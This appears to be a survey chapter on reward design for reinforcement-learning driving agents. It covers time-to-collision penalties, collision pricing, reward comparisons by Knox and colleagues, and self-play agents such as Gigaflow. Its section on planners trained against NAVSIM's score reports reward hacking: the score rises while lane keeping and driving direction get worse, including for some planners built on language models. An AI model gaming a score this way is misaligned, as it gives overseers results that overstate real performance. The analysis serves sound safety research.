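TTC leaves out more than the leader's braking. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) notes that it does not account for acceleration or braking by either vehicle. The conventional formula also covers only motion along the lane. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) gives this as a reason to extend the formula to sideswipes.

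Suppose a car is waiting on a side road with its bumper 2 metres from the agent's path. The agent is 17 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. A constant-velocity projection assumes the waiting car stays still, so TTC is infinite. If the car pulls out at 3 m/s², it reaches the agent's path 1.15 seconds later, just as the agent arrives. The agent would have needed almost 19 metres to stop, even with an instant reaction.

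*CaRL* projects each vehicle along its current steering angle, which helps predict a turn that has already begun but not one that is about to begin. A designer could assume that every waiting car will pull out in front of the agent, but the agent would then drive very slowly past each side road.

Some checks leave out even more. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) criticises the TTC check in HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, on three grounds. The check tests the path the agent plans, which may differ from the path the agent drives. It gives a yes-or-no result at only two time shifts, 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. It also moves the agent's car forward while leaving every other vehicle frozen.

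Because the check treats other road users as stationary, it can both raise false alarms and miss real collisions. An agent doing 20 m/s that is 15 metres behind a car doing 18 m/s has a TTC of 7.5 seconds, but the check moves the agent 20 metres in one second and predicts a crash. If the agent is doing 5 m/s and an oncoming car 15 metres away is doing 20 m/s, they will collide in 0.6 seconds, but the check moves the agent only 5 metres and predicts no crash.

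The replacement TTC calculation uses the path actually driven. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes it as projecting all valid vehicles forward together in steps of 0.2 seconds, up to one second. A collision predicted after 0.6 seconds scores 0.6, and the score is 1 if none is predicted. The new TTC values can't be compared with the simulator's original ones.

Checking at only a few moments can leave loopholes in other scores too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on a modified version of a score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people. The original score compares them only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path could drift in between without lowering the score. As a precaution, the training version checks the path at every second from 1 to 5. This change didn't concern TTC.

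### Vehicles outside the check, and the driver behind

A TTC term can protect only against the road users it covers. Tang and colleagues' large penalty applies to vehicles ahead. In *CaRL*, each nuPlan training scene contains at most the 50 vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 10 bicycles nearest to the recorded human driver, so a few near the agent could be missing if it has moved far from the human's position. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) checks every moving or fixed object tracked in the recorded scene, which takes more computation.

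If the check covers only vehicles ahead, an agent can keep its own TTC above the threshold while endangering the driver behind. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with a car 10 metres behind at the same speed. To keep its distance from the car in front, it brakes at 6 m/s² for one second. The gap behind is then 7 metres and closing at 6 m/s, which gives the following driver a TTC of 1.2 seconds.

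Whether the agent is penalized for a resulting crash depends on the simulator. CARLA counts being hit from behind as the agent's fault. In nuPlan, the Tübingen group ignored collisions during training if the agent's car was stationary, because replayed traffic can't avoid a stopped car. An agent that brakes to a halt and is then hit therefore receives no penalty for the collision.

Applying the threshold to vehicles behind as well would fix this, but the agent would then be penalized when another driver tailgates it through no fault of its own. It could reduce that penalty by speeding up towards the car in front. UN Regulation 157 instead limits how hard a lane change may force the approaching driver to brake. A reward function could include a similar limit, but the designer would have to estimate how quickly that driver reacts.

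### After the threshold has been crossed

A yes-or-no penalty doesn't grow with the danger, and if it lasts, it can also leave later near misses unpenalized. In nuPlan, the *CaRL* penalty lasts until the drive ends, so after a near miss in the third second of a 15-second drive, further near misses add no penalty unless they end in a collision.

This is a deduction from the rule, and the agent would have difficulty exploiting it. During training, a separate network that estimates future reward receives the remaining duration of the penalty, but the policy does not. The agent therefore can't tell directly that its next near miss will add no penalty. More likely, the agent learns less strongly to avoid near misses, because some of those it learns from add no penalty.

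*Beyond Policy Support* multiplies the reward for progress by a TTC factor between 0.1 and 1, and subtracts a further penalty when TTC is nearly critical. This makes a severe near miss worse than a mild one, but the designer has to choose a second TTC weight. A collision at any point in a 3.2-second stretch replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5.

### Thresholds that are too cautious

A high τ can also stop an agent from merging. Suppose traffic in the next lane moves at 25 m/s with 2,000 vehicles an hour, so the average free gap between 5-metre cars is 40 metres. An agent joining at 15 m/s with τ = 4 seconds needs a gap of 45 metres, 40 behind it and 5 for itself. It has to wait for an above-average gap or incur the penalty. With τ = 2 seconds, 25 metres would be enough. The same gap would be enough with τ = 4 seconds if the agent first reached 20 m/s, but a short slip road may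 not leave room to accelerate.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that published results show over-caution. They compared eight planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan while other traffic replays its recorded movements. In Bench2Drive, planners drive 220 short CARLA routes among cars that react to them. SafeDrive had the highest TTC score on NAVSIM, at 97.2, but came fifth in driving score on Bench2Drive.

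Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's Bench2Drive score to penalties for driving too slowly, but their own figures make that doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score of 84.3 was the third highest, and two planners with less progress beat it on Bench2Drive. The version of the driving score they say they used also counts slow driving separately. Across the eight planners, the correlation between TTC scores and driving scores was 0.59. That could easily be chance with so few planners, and most of their TTC scores lay within three points of each other.

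### What planners trained on a score have done

The best observed evidence comes from planners trained on NAVSIM's PDM score. This score multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and leaving the road by an average of progress, TTC and comfort, weighted 5:5:2. According to *Centaur* (2025), a plan fails on TTC if continuing at constant velocity from any point along it would cause a collision within one second.

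In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared released planners trained by imitation with versions trained further, or upgraded, by reinforcement learning. They didn't retrain any of them. Higher is better in every column except heading jitter, which measures how much a planned path wiggles.

| Planner | PDM score | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
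|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

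All five planners scored higher, but four got worse at lane keeping and planned less steady paths. Three of those four also clearly got worse at driving in the right direction (Qwen-Drive's change could be due to chance). The fifth planner, NoRD, improved on every measure, possibly because it started from a much lower score or because it chooses its paths from a fixed set taken from human driving.

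The PDM score gives no weight to lane keeping or driving direction. To confirm this, the researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that differed in direction but had the same TTC and comfort scores. The wrong-way trajectories went almost 9 metres against the direction of traffic on average, and the mean score difference was 0.00002. TTC doesn't reveal wrong-way driving until there is oncoming traffic.

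Comfort is closer to a TTC threshold because it is also scored as pass or fail. After reinforcement learning, a planner called Plan-R1 gained 3.4 points on nuPlan's 100-point scale in replayed traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic. Its peak forward jerk also rose, by 0.14 and 0.21 m/s³ respectively, but the share of drives that passed the comfort test hardly changed. This can happen even when a planner stays well within the limits. On a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, two versions of DiffusionDrive used only about a third of the permitted comfort range on average, so their motion could change considerably without affecting the score.

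The researchers also tested whether the gains hold when the planner makes a new plan every half second, using 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed on them or similar ones. When a simulated controller tracked the plans, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.697 to 0.834. When the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398, and the number of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 26 to 111. Both ReCogDrive planners showed the same reversal, while NoRD improved in both conditions.

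In an earlier set of runs with exact playback, 83% of the plans from the trained Qwen-Drive predicted that the car would slow down between 0.5 and 1 second ahead. But the next plan took over after 0.5 seconds and tended to replace the slowdown with a higher speed. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions raised the planned speed. A TTC check on such plans would assume braking that never happens. *TerraTransfer++* points out this risk in scoring plans. However, the measured failures were mainly lost progress and leaving the road.

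None of this shows a planner exploiting a TTC threshold. The Tübingen group's score-tuned nuPlan agent comes closer, since its reward included TTC. Its TTC sub-score improved while its collision sub-score fell slightly, but the fall amounts to only one or two collisions over 1,118 scenes. Published measurements of how close trained agents stay to τ are hard to find, so the claim that they drive right at the threshold is still mostly a deduction. There is much better evidence that agents get worse at things a score leaves out or grades coarsely.

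### A risk term built on RSS

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) builds RSS distances into a reward to try to fill several of these gaps.

The agent earns 50 points for arriving, or 25 if it is too far from the lane's centre. It loses 50 for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. Each of these ends the drive. At every other step, the reward is the sum of terms on several levels. The agent earns up to 1 for progress and loses 1 for breaking a coded traffic rule. Driving style has a weight of 1/4 and comfort 1/16. The risk term is on the same level as progress.

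The risk term is the average of two penalties, one for geometry and one for motion. Most of them use the same formula:

P = [ ((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^p_y + 1 ]^(−4)

Here dₓ and d_y are the distances between the two vehicles' centres, lengthwise and sideways, and cₓ and c_y are the distances at which they would touch. The desired clearances are rₓ and r_y. The exponents pₓ and p_y are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more. The penalty is 1 at contact. For a car directly ahead, it is 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. (As printed, the formula gives almost no risk for a car in the same lane, because the sideways fraction is then negative and an even power makes it large. The software presumably treats negative values as zero.)

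The geometric penalty uses fixed desired clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, while the motion penalty uses RSS distances. If the agent and the car ahead both travel at 6 m/s, TTC is infinite, but the paper's settings still give a desired gap of 7.4 metres, so the motion penalty covers tailgating. It has separate versions for oncoming vehicles, fixed obstacles and sideways movement.

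For crossing vehicles, the motion penalty uses TTC. The method draws a circle around each vehicle and calculates when the circles would touch, assuming both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. The penalty is log₁₀(7/TTC), with TTC in seconds, so it rises from 0 at 7 seconds to its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds. If several vehicles pose a risk, only the most dangerous one counts.

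The team trained three agents in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The agents used a camera and a laser scanner, and chose a target speed and a sideways offset. The basic reward had rules and progress, the second added driving style and comfort, and the full reward added risk. Testing took place at three junctions the agents hadn't seen, with three levels of traffic. These are percentages of drives:

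| Traffic | Outcome | Basic | Without risk | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Collision | 42.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| | Off the road | 23.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| | Success | 34.2 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| 75% | Collision | 55.6 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| | Off the road | 17.7 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| | Success | 26.6 | 45.5 | 60.6 |
| 100% | Collision | 61.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 |
| | Off the road | 16.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| | Success | 21.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 |

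The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average, which matches the mean fall in percentage points when the risk term is added to the reward. The relative fall is larger, between 38% and 45%. With the risk term, the agent's average speed was slightly higher in light traffic and only slightly lower in heavy traffic, so it didn't reduce collisions by driving much more slowly.

In the heaviest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 points, but drives off the road rose by 12.8, offsetting part of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. A likely cause is that the risk term pushes the agent away from other vehicles at every step, including sideways. A low penalty for leaving the road doesn't explain the rise, because at any speed below the maximum that penalty is larger than the one for a collision.

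The comparison shows that some risk term is much better than none for this agent. It doesn't show that RSS distances are better than a plain TTC penalty, because none of the three agents had a TTC penalty. The agents also drove at no more than 6 m/s (22 km/h), where following distances are short. They learned by a form of Q-learning, and the Tübingen group expected such methods to struggle with sparse rewards. A risk term at every step may therefore help these agents more than it would help one trained with PPO.

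## When does a driving reward prefer a crash to a delay?

When a driving reward is a weighted sum, a collision carries a finite penalty, and the other terms can add up to match it. This can happen even when each term looks sensible by itself, because the collision penalty is applied once, while small penalties and rewards recur at every time step.

### What a second is worth

The intersection reward of Isele and colleagues adds 1 point for getting through and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Without the time penalty, an agent that crashes on one trip in 11 has an average return of zero, the same as an agent that never sets off. The time penalty raises this break-even crash rate. A car that stays put for the full 20 seconds loses 1 point, a four-second crossing earns 0.8, and a crash halfway across loses 10.1, so driving has the higher expected return unless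 the agent crashes on more than about one trip in six.

At a real junction, a driver usually chooses between going now and waiting for a larger gap. A crash loses the agent about 11 points (the penalty plus the missed reward for arriving), and each second of waiting loses it 0.05. Going five seconds sooner therefore raises the expected return as long as it adds less than 2.3 percentage points to the risk of a crash, or one extra crash in every 44 attempts.

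A designer who finds the agent too hesitant might raise the time penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 per step. The agent then loses as many points by waiting 20 seconds as it does in a collision, down from 200 seconds, and saving five seconds offsets an extra crash risk of about 25%. Isele and colleagues let a drive last 60 seconds where obstacles block the view. With the higher penalty, a car that waits the full 60 seconds loses 30 points, compared with 11 for a car that crashes after two seconds.

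Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting, but it also shrinks the reward for a late arrival. The intersection agent used γ = 0.99 per step, so at the published time penalty even an endless wait loses at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point, and no delay is as bad as an immediate collision. But because a late arrival earns less, saving five seconds justifies an extra crash risk of 3.7%, more than without discounting.

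The trained wait-or-go agent hardly ever failed a left turn, so it drove far more safely than these weights require. Presumably the simulated traffic had enough safe gaps that waiting for one added little delay. How the reward weighs time against risk matters more when safe gaps are rare.

### Crashing to stop the losses

If a collision ends the drive, it also stops the per-step penalties, so crashing has a higher return than continuing whenever continuing would lose more reward than the collision penalty. Time-to-collision (TTC) penalties make this outcome more likely because they can be large and last for several seconds.

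Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for every 0.1-second step with TTC below the threshold τ, and 20 for a collision. Three seconds of close driving loses 30 points, so an agent that faces three such seconds does 10 points better by crashing at once, unless it can expect to gain more than that later in the drive. Discounting at 0.99 per step only reduces the penalty for the three seconds to 26, which is still more than the penalty for a collision.

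Ordinary braking can take this long. Suppose τ is 4 seconds, and the agent comes round a bend at 20 m/s to find a stationary queue 52 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop it 2 metres short of the queue after five seconds. TTC stays below 4 seconds almost throughout, because the gap shrinks along with the speed:

| | Steps below τ | Collision penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in time | 49 | 0 | −49 |
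| Doesn't brake, and hits the queue | 26 | −20 | −46 |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in time | 25 | 0 | −25 |

An agent with good brakes should brake hard. But if it can decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², like the highway agent of Kumar and colleagues, it gets a higher return from hitting the queue than from stopping. A collision penalty above about 23 would correct this case, but the same stop from 30 m/s needs a penalty of about 36. The reward of Tang and colleagues penalizes one step below the time-to-collision threshold as much as a collision, so two such steps carry a larger penalty than a crash.

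Published measurements of agents that crash for this reason are hard to find, but simulator developers do guard against it. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the open-source simulator highway-env, forbids negative rewards because an agent might otherwise crash to end a drive that is going badly. The simulator's usual reward combines speed and collisions and is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The page also states that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is true only if the agent can't affect how long the drive lasts. When a crash ends the drive, a constant added at each step rewards the agent for surviving, which is why the ban on negative rewards works.

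The reward in *CaRL* has similar protection. It gives no negative rewards apart from a small deduction when the drive ends, so an agent avoids no penalties by ending the drive early. But rewarding every step can also encourage agents to delay, as when the Roach agents waited at green lights.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues devised a test that a designer can run on paper before any training. The designer picks two drives whose ranking people would agree on, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the reward ranks them in the same order. In their version, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked.

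They assumed that the first car incurs no avoidable penalties before the crash. Where a paper gives too little information to estimate the length of a route, they assumed 1 km. They also left out discounting, as is usual for tasks with a definite end, although nearly all the papers they examined discount future rewards to help training.

Of the ten papers they examined closely, one had a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the other nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. These are six of the nine:

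| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (the three-term reward) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving at a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two rewards pass. (For the crash among pedestrians, the paper prints −516, which appears to be a slip. Its collision penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), gives −2,342 at the assumed speed, and the paper's later results match that figure.)

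The highway reward is an example of how the others fail. It gives at most 1 point per step, at an assumed 30 steps a second, and subtracts 10 for a collision. A crash therefore cancels only the reward earned in a third of a second at top speed. Discounting weakens the penalty further for a car about to set off, shrinking a 10-point penalty 22 seconds ahead to about 0.01 points.

In the roundabout task, a parked car loses 0.1 points per step for 50 seconds. Even a crash at the very start has a higher return, because it loses only about 11 points. With the discounting used in training, the parked car still loses about 29 points. Another of the seven failing rewards, for town driving in CARLA, subtracts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time.

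Knox and colleagues make an exception for the racing game, which they don't hold to real-world safety standards. Without it, six of eight rewards fail.

Arrival has the highest return in all nine reward functions, so none of them ranks a crash above a safe drive that is equally available. The fault is in their ranking of a dangerous drive against not driving. Human drivers face that choice too, for example when they decide whether to stay at home in a snowstorm.

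### How many crashes would justify parking?

A reward can pass this test and still allow far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and calculated how often the car must arrive for driving to be only as good as parking. At this indifference point, the probability of arrival p satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. For the three-term reward, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is 0.835, or about five arrivals for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway, so the car covers about 110 metres per collision. For the reward for driving among pedestrians, the indifference point is about 25 arrivals per crash on routes of 40 metres, or 1 km per collision.

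They compared these figures with crashes reported to the police in the United States. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they put at 37 times the usual rate for that age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving among pedestrians, would favour driving over parking for an agent that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

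The comparison per kilometre is somewhat harsh, because the police don't hear of every minor collision and a 40-metre route through a crowd is difficult throughout. If an ordinary journey has one such stretch per kilometre, the strictest reward reaches its indifference point at about 26 km per collision, while the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. The gap is much smaller but still almost eighty-fold, so the conclusion holds.

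The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and they describe how researchers priced crashes in the early years of the field.

### Tuning by watching the agent

The trial-and-error tuning that all eight teams described to Knox and colleagues may help explain the low collision penalties. A designer who watches test drives will quickly notice a car that refuses to move, and will be tempted to lower the penalty. But the designer would need thousands of drives to notice that the car crashes once in 1,000 drives instead of once in 10,000.

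Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers had already removed them through tuning. They approve of trial and error in two situations. A designer may use it to adjust shaping terms that are separate from the real reward, since shaping is part of the training method. A designer may also revise the real reward if watching the agent has changed their view of what good driving is.

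For less obvious faults, they recommend another calculation on paper. The designer takes a recorded drive with some unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the fault. The comparison at the stationary queue works the same way.

### Why not raise the collision penalty?

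The usual reply to these tests is that a heavy collision penalty teaches the agent not to move. An untrained agent crashes often, so when crashes are very expensive, the quickest way to improve its return is to stop driving. For the three-term reward, the largest penalty at which driving still beats parking depends on how often the agent crashes:

| Crossings that end in a crash | Largest workable penalty |
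|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 179 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 180,000 |

The last row corresponds to the drunk teenager's rate of one collision per 2,000 km, with crossings of 20 metres. If training started with a penalty of 180,000, an agent that crashed on half its attempts would have an expected return of about −90,000 for driving and −1 for staying put. Once it stopped moving, it would no longer collect the experience it needs to improve. The collision-only *DriveMind* baselines, which barely moved, are an extreme case of this problem.

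Knox and colleagues accept that agents can get stuck like this, but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. As the table shows, the workable penalty rises as the agent improves, so no fixed value suits all of training. The reward is also supposed to define the task, and how bad a collision is doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives.

Their answer is to set the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the policy improves. The leniency is a temporary form of shaping. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the true reward defines. A designer could also begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained to imitate people.

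They propose this schedule but don't test it, and its last stage looks difficult. At one crash in 100,000 crossings, the intersection agent's 250,000 training drives would contain two or three crashes, each with a penalty 180,000 times as large as the reward for arriving. The Farama Foundation notes that keeping rewards within a small, fixed range helps deep reinforcement learning in practice, and a penalty this large would make the range very wide. If safety were strictly ranked ahead of progress, the designer would not have to choose such a number.

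### The tests on recent rewards

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* lists every term and weight of its 2026 reward, so the same tests are possible. Each simulated car trains with its own random weights, but the paper also specifies a fixed "careful-driver" setting. In that setting, reaching the goal adds 1 point, and a collision at v metres per second subtracts 3 + 0.1v points. For a smooth drive of up to 20 seconds without other violations, the remaining terms add up to a few hundredths of a point.

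A crash at 10 m/s therefore has a return of about −4, a parked car about 0 and a safe arrival about 1. Unlike most of the older rewards, this one passes the preference test, but its indifference point is much less reassuring, at about one crash in five trips. If a trip covers 200 metres, that is roughly 0.9 km per collision, close to the figure for the strictest reward in the earlier survey.

The resulting agent was nevertheless fairly cautious. The researchers used the reward to train a teacher agent, trained a camera-based planner to copy it, and tested the planner in HUGSIM. The planner's average speed at collision was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for a planner of the same design trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, where other cars behave most aggressively, the cautious planner gave way and often got stuck. It scored 21.6 there, against 32.5 for the faster planner. The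 paper attributes the faster planner's higher score to its speed, which happened to carry it clear of the aggressive cars, so the benchmark's score favoured riskier driving in these scenes.

The CARLA version of the reward in *CaRL* fails the preference test. A car that crashes halfway along the route gets a return of 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car gets 0. CARLA's driving score ranks the two cars in the same order. With a penalty factor of 0.6, for example, the crashed car scores 30 and the parked car 0. A designer who matches the reward to this benchmark therefore also ranks crashing above staying parked.

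The nuPlan version passes because of its constant bonus for avoiding serious infractions. A car that stops immediately and stays there earns about 60 points, and a car that crashes halfway earns about 50. But a completed drive earns 100, so driving has the higher expected return unless the agent crashes on more than about four drives in five.

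## What does an agent do about traffic rules that the reward leaves out?

A designer who leaves a rule out of the reward may hope that the agent learns it anyway. The omission makes the agent indifferent to the rule, as Knox and colleagues point out, but an indifferent agent has no preference for breaking rules either. It gains by breaking one only if

G > Δp × L,

where G is the reward gained by breaking the rule (usually by saving time), Δp is the added probability of a collision, and L is the return lost in a collision. Driving on the wrong side of a busy road makes a crash very likely, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even without a reward term. Coming to a complete stop at an empty junction with a clear view prevents no crash. Δp is then zero, and any saving of time is enough to justify driving through.

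Two projects provide evidence on which rules agents learn this way. Both use self-play, in which copies of the same learning policy drive the surrounding vehicles. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulator called Gigaflow. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu used a similar method, then tested which traffic rules their agents followed.

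### Gigaflow and its reward

In Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a simulated town, and one neural network controls them all. They range in size from a pedestrian to a 7-metre vehicle. Each starts at a random place and must reach a random destination, sometimes through waypoints. The towns are eight CARLA maps, which the simulator also stretches, skews and mirrors. The agents drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single server, for about $8,000 at the paper's rates. Their training used no recordings of human driving.

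The table shows Gigaflow's reward next to the Tartu version. At the start of each drive, every road user gets its own random weights for most terms, drawn from the ranges shown, and the network receives these weights as input.

| Event or behaviour | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision at v metres per second | −(0 to 3) − 0.1v | −(0 to 1) × (1 + 0.1v) |
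| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −(0 to 1) × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration (in Gigaflow, also jerk) | up to −0.1 per step for each limit exceeded | up to −0.01 per step |
| Facing against the lane's direction | up to −0.025 per second, more at speed | up to −0.25 per second |
| Position in the lane | small bonus near a preferred line, penalty further away | same form |
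| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.0025 per second | same |
| Reversing | up to −0.0075 per second | no term |
| Time passing, unless the car is waiting | −0.000025 per second | no term |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, although it has ten terms. Each driver gets random weights on those terms, so some drive carefully, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Because no driver can see another's weights, the network has to learn to cope with all of these drivers. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

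The random weights also allow a fairly direct test of the indifference argument, since a term with a weight near zero is almost the same as a missing one. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the red-light weight given to the trained network, the agent became more likely to run red lights. In the Tartu simulator, pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions.

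### Results on benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on several benchmarks without further training. Its driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were 93, 99 and 92, compared with 90, 92 and 83 for the best hand-written driver. The third set is an older and easier version of the one on which *CaRL* scored 64. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the network scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner.

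The reward has no time-to-collision (TTC) term, yet the agent's TTC sub-score on nuPlan was 93.8. PDM-Hybrid, a planner that scores candidate paths partly on TTC, got 93.5. By avoiding collisions with unpredictable drivers, the agent seems to have learned to keep TTC above nuPlan's limit about as often as PDM-Hybrid does.

In a longer test, the agents drove over 3 million km on average between incidents. This isn't comparable to the average for American drivers, which is about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. Every car in the test was a copy of the same agent, set to drive carefully, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. Also, only collisions and leaving the road counted as incidents, so an agent could break other traffic rules without affecting the figure.

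### Which rules the Gigaflow reward covers

The reward has terms for red lights, lane direction, lane position and reversing, but none for speeding, right of way or pedestrian crossings. The simulator caps each vehicle's speed, so the agent's near-perfect nuPlan score for speed limits probably doesn't show that it learned a rule the reward leaves out. The researchers describe agents merging in turn and managing roundabouts, but the benchmarks they used don't score whether the car with right of way went first.

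It is unclear whether the reward penalises running stop signs. The paper's main text lists this among the penalties, but the detailed definition in the appendix penalises crossing a stop line only at a red light. The agent hardly ever ran a stop sign on the CARLA routes, as one would expect if the reward had a stop-sign term. If it didn't, the agent learned to obey stop signs even though doing so slowed it down and had very little benefit for it.

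Gigaflow discounts rewards by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a four-second stop reduces the value of later rewards by 1.3%, or about 0.013 points for an agent with one destination ahead. A careful agent that collides at 5 m/s loses 3.5 points and misses the destination, for a total loss of about 4.5 points. Stopping therefore raises the expected reward if it lowers the risk of a collision by at least 0.3 percentage points, which is plausible at a busy or hidden junction but not at an empty one with a clear view. This makes it more likely that the reward did penalise running stop signs, or that the test software showed them to the agent as red lights.

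An agent may break even a rule that has its own reward term if obeying it takes too long. The same agent loses about 0.03 points by waiting ten seconds at a red light, far less than the maximum penalty of 1 for running it. But an agent with three waypoints and a destination ahead can collect up to 4 points, and it could lose as much as 1.3 by waiting two minutes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. The trained agents still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the agents being reactive. The network has no memory, so it has no record of how long the agent has been waiting.

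### The Tartu agents

Sisask and colleagues hope to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each training drive takes place in a 200-metre square and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. The simulator puts 32 vehicles in the square, along with stationary cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths and don't react to traffic.

They trained two networks, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The first, called Deep Sets, condenses each type of observation into a short summary and has a memory. The second is a Transformer, which relates all the observed objects to one another but uses only current observations. Each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. In that time, the faster Deep Sets network gathered 630 years of driving experience, and the Transformer gathered 57. Gigaflow's agents had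 about 9,500 years.

For testing, the researchers set every reward weight to the highest value used in training. These are the results on CARLA's standard test routes, with violations as rates (CARLA normally counts them per kilometre):

| | Driving score | Route completion | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 1.18 | 0.55 |
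| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% | 2.20 | 0.73 |

### Stop signs

The Tartu reward has no stop-sign term by design. The city's map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are much more common, so the team treated them all as yield lines. They didn't want the car to stop unless it had to let someone pass.

They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the agent had no need to interact with the cars there. In another 24%, the agent stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

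Most of the violations therefore fit the explanation that the agent skips a stop when stopping would prevent nothing. The dangerous cases don't fit it, because a well-trained agent would have avoided the risk of a collision. The sample contains only violations, so it doesn't show how often the agent gave way when it needed to.

### Who goes first?

To test whether cars respect priority, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes on the Tartu map. In each, one car approaches a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approaches from a side road with a yield line. If both kept their speed, they would collide. The Transformer controlled both cars, and there were no collisions. But the main-road car, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the agents and reran the scenes, the outcome changed in only one.

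A priority rule prevents crashes by making one driver wait, and it is equally safe whichever driver that is, as long as both expect the same thing. Suppose a car loses 0.05 points for waiting and 1.5 for a collision. The two cars together lose 0.05 whether the side-road car or the main-road car waits. Self-play therefore gives the agents a strong reason to agree on an order, but no reason to choose the legal one. The result of 37 scenes against 26 is consistent with the law having no influence, since 63 fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

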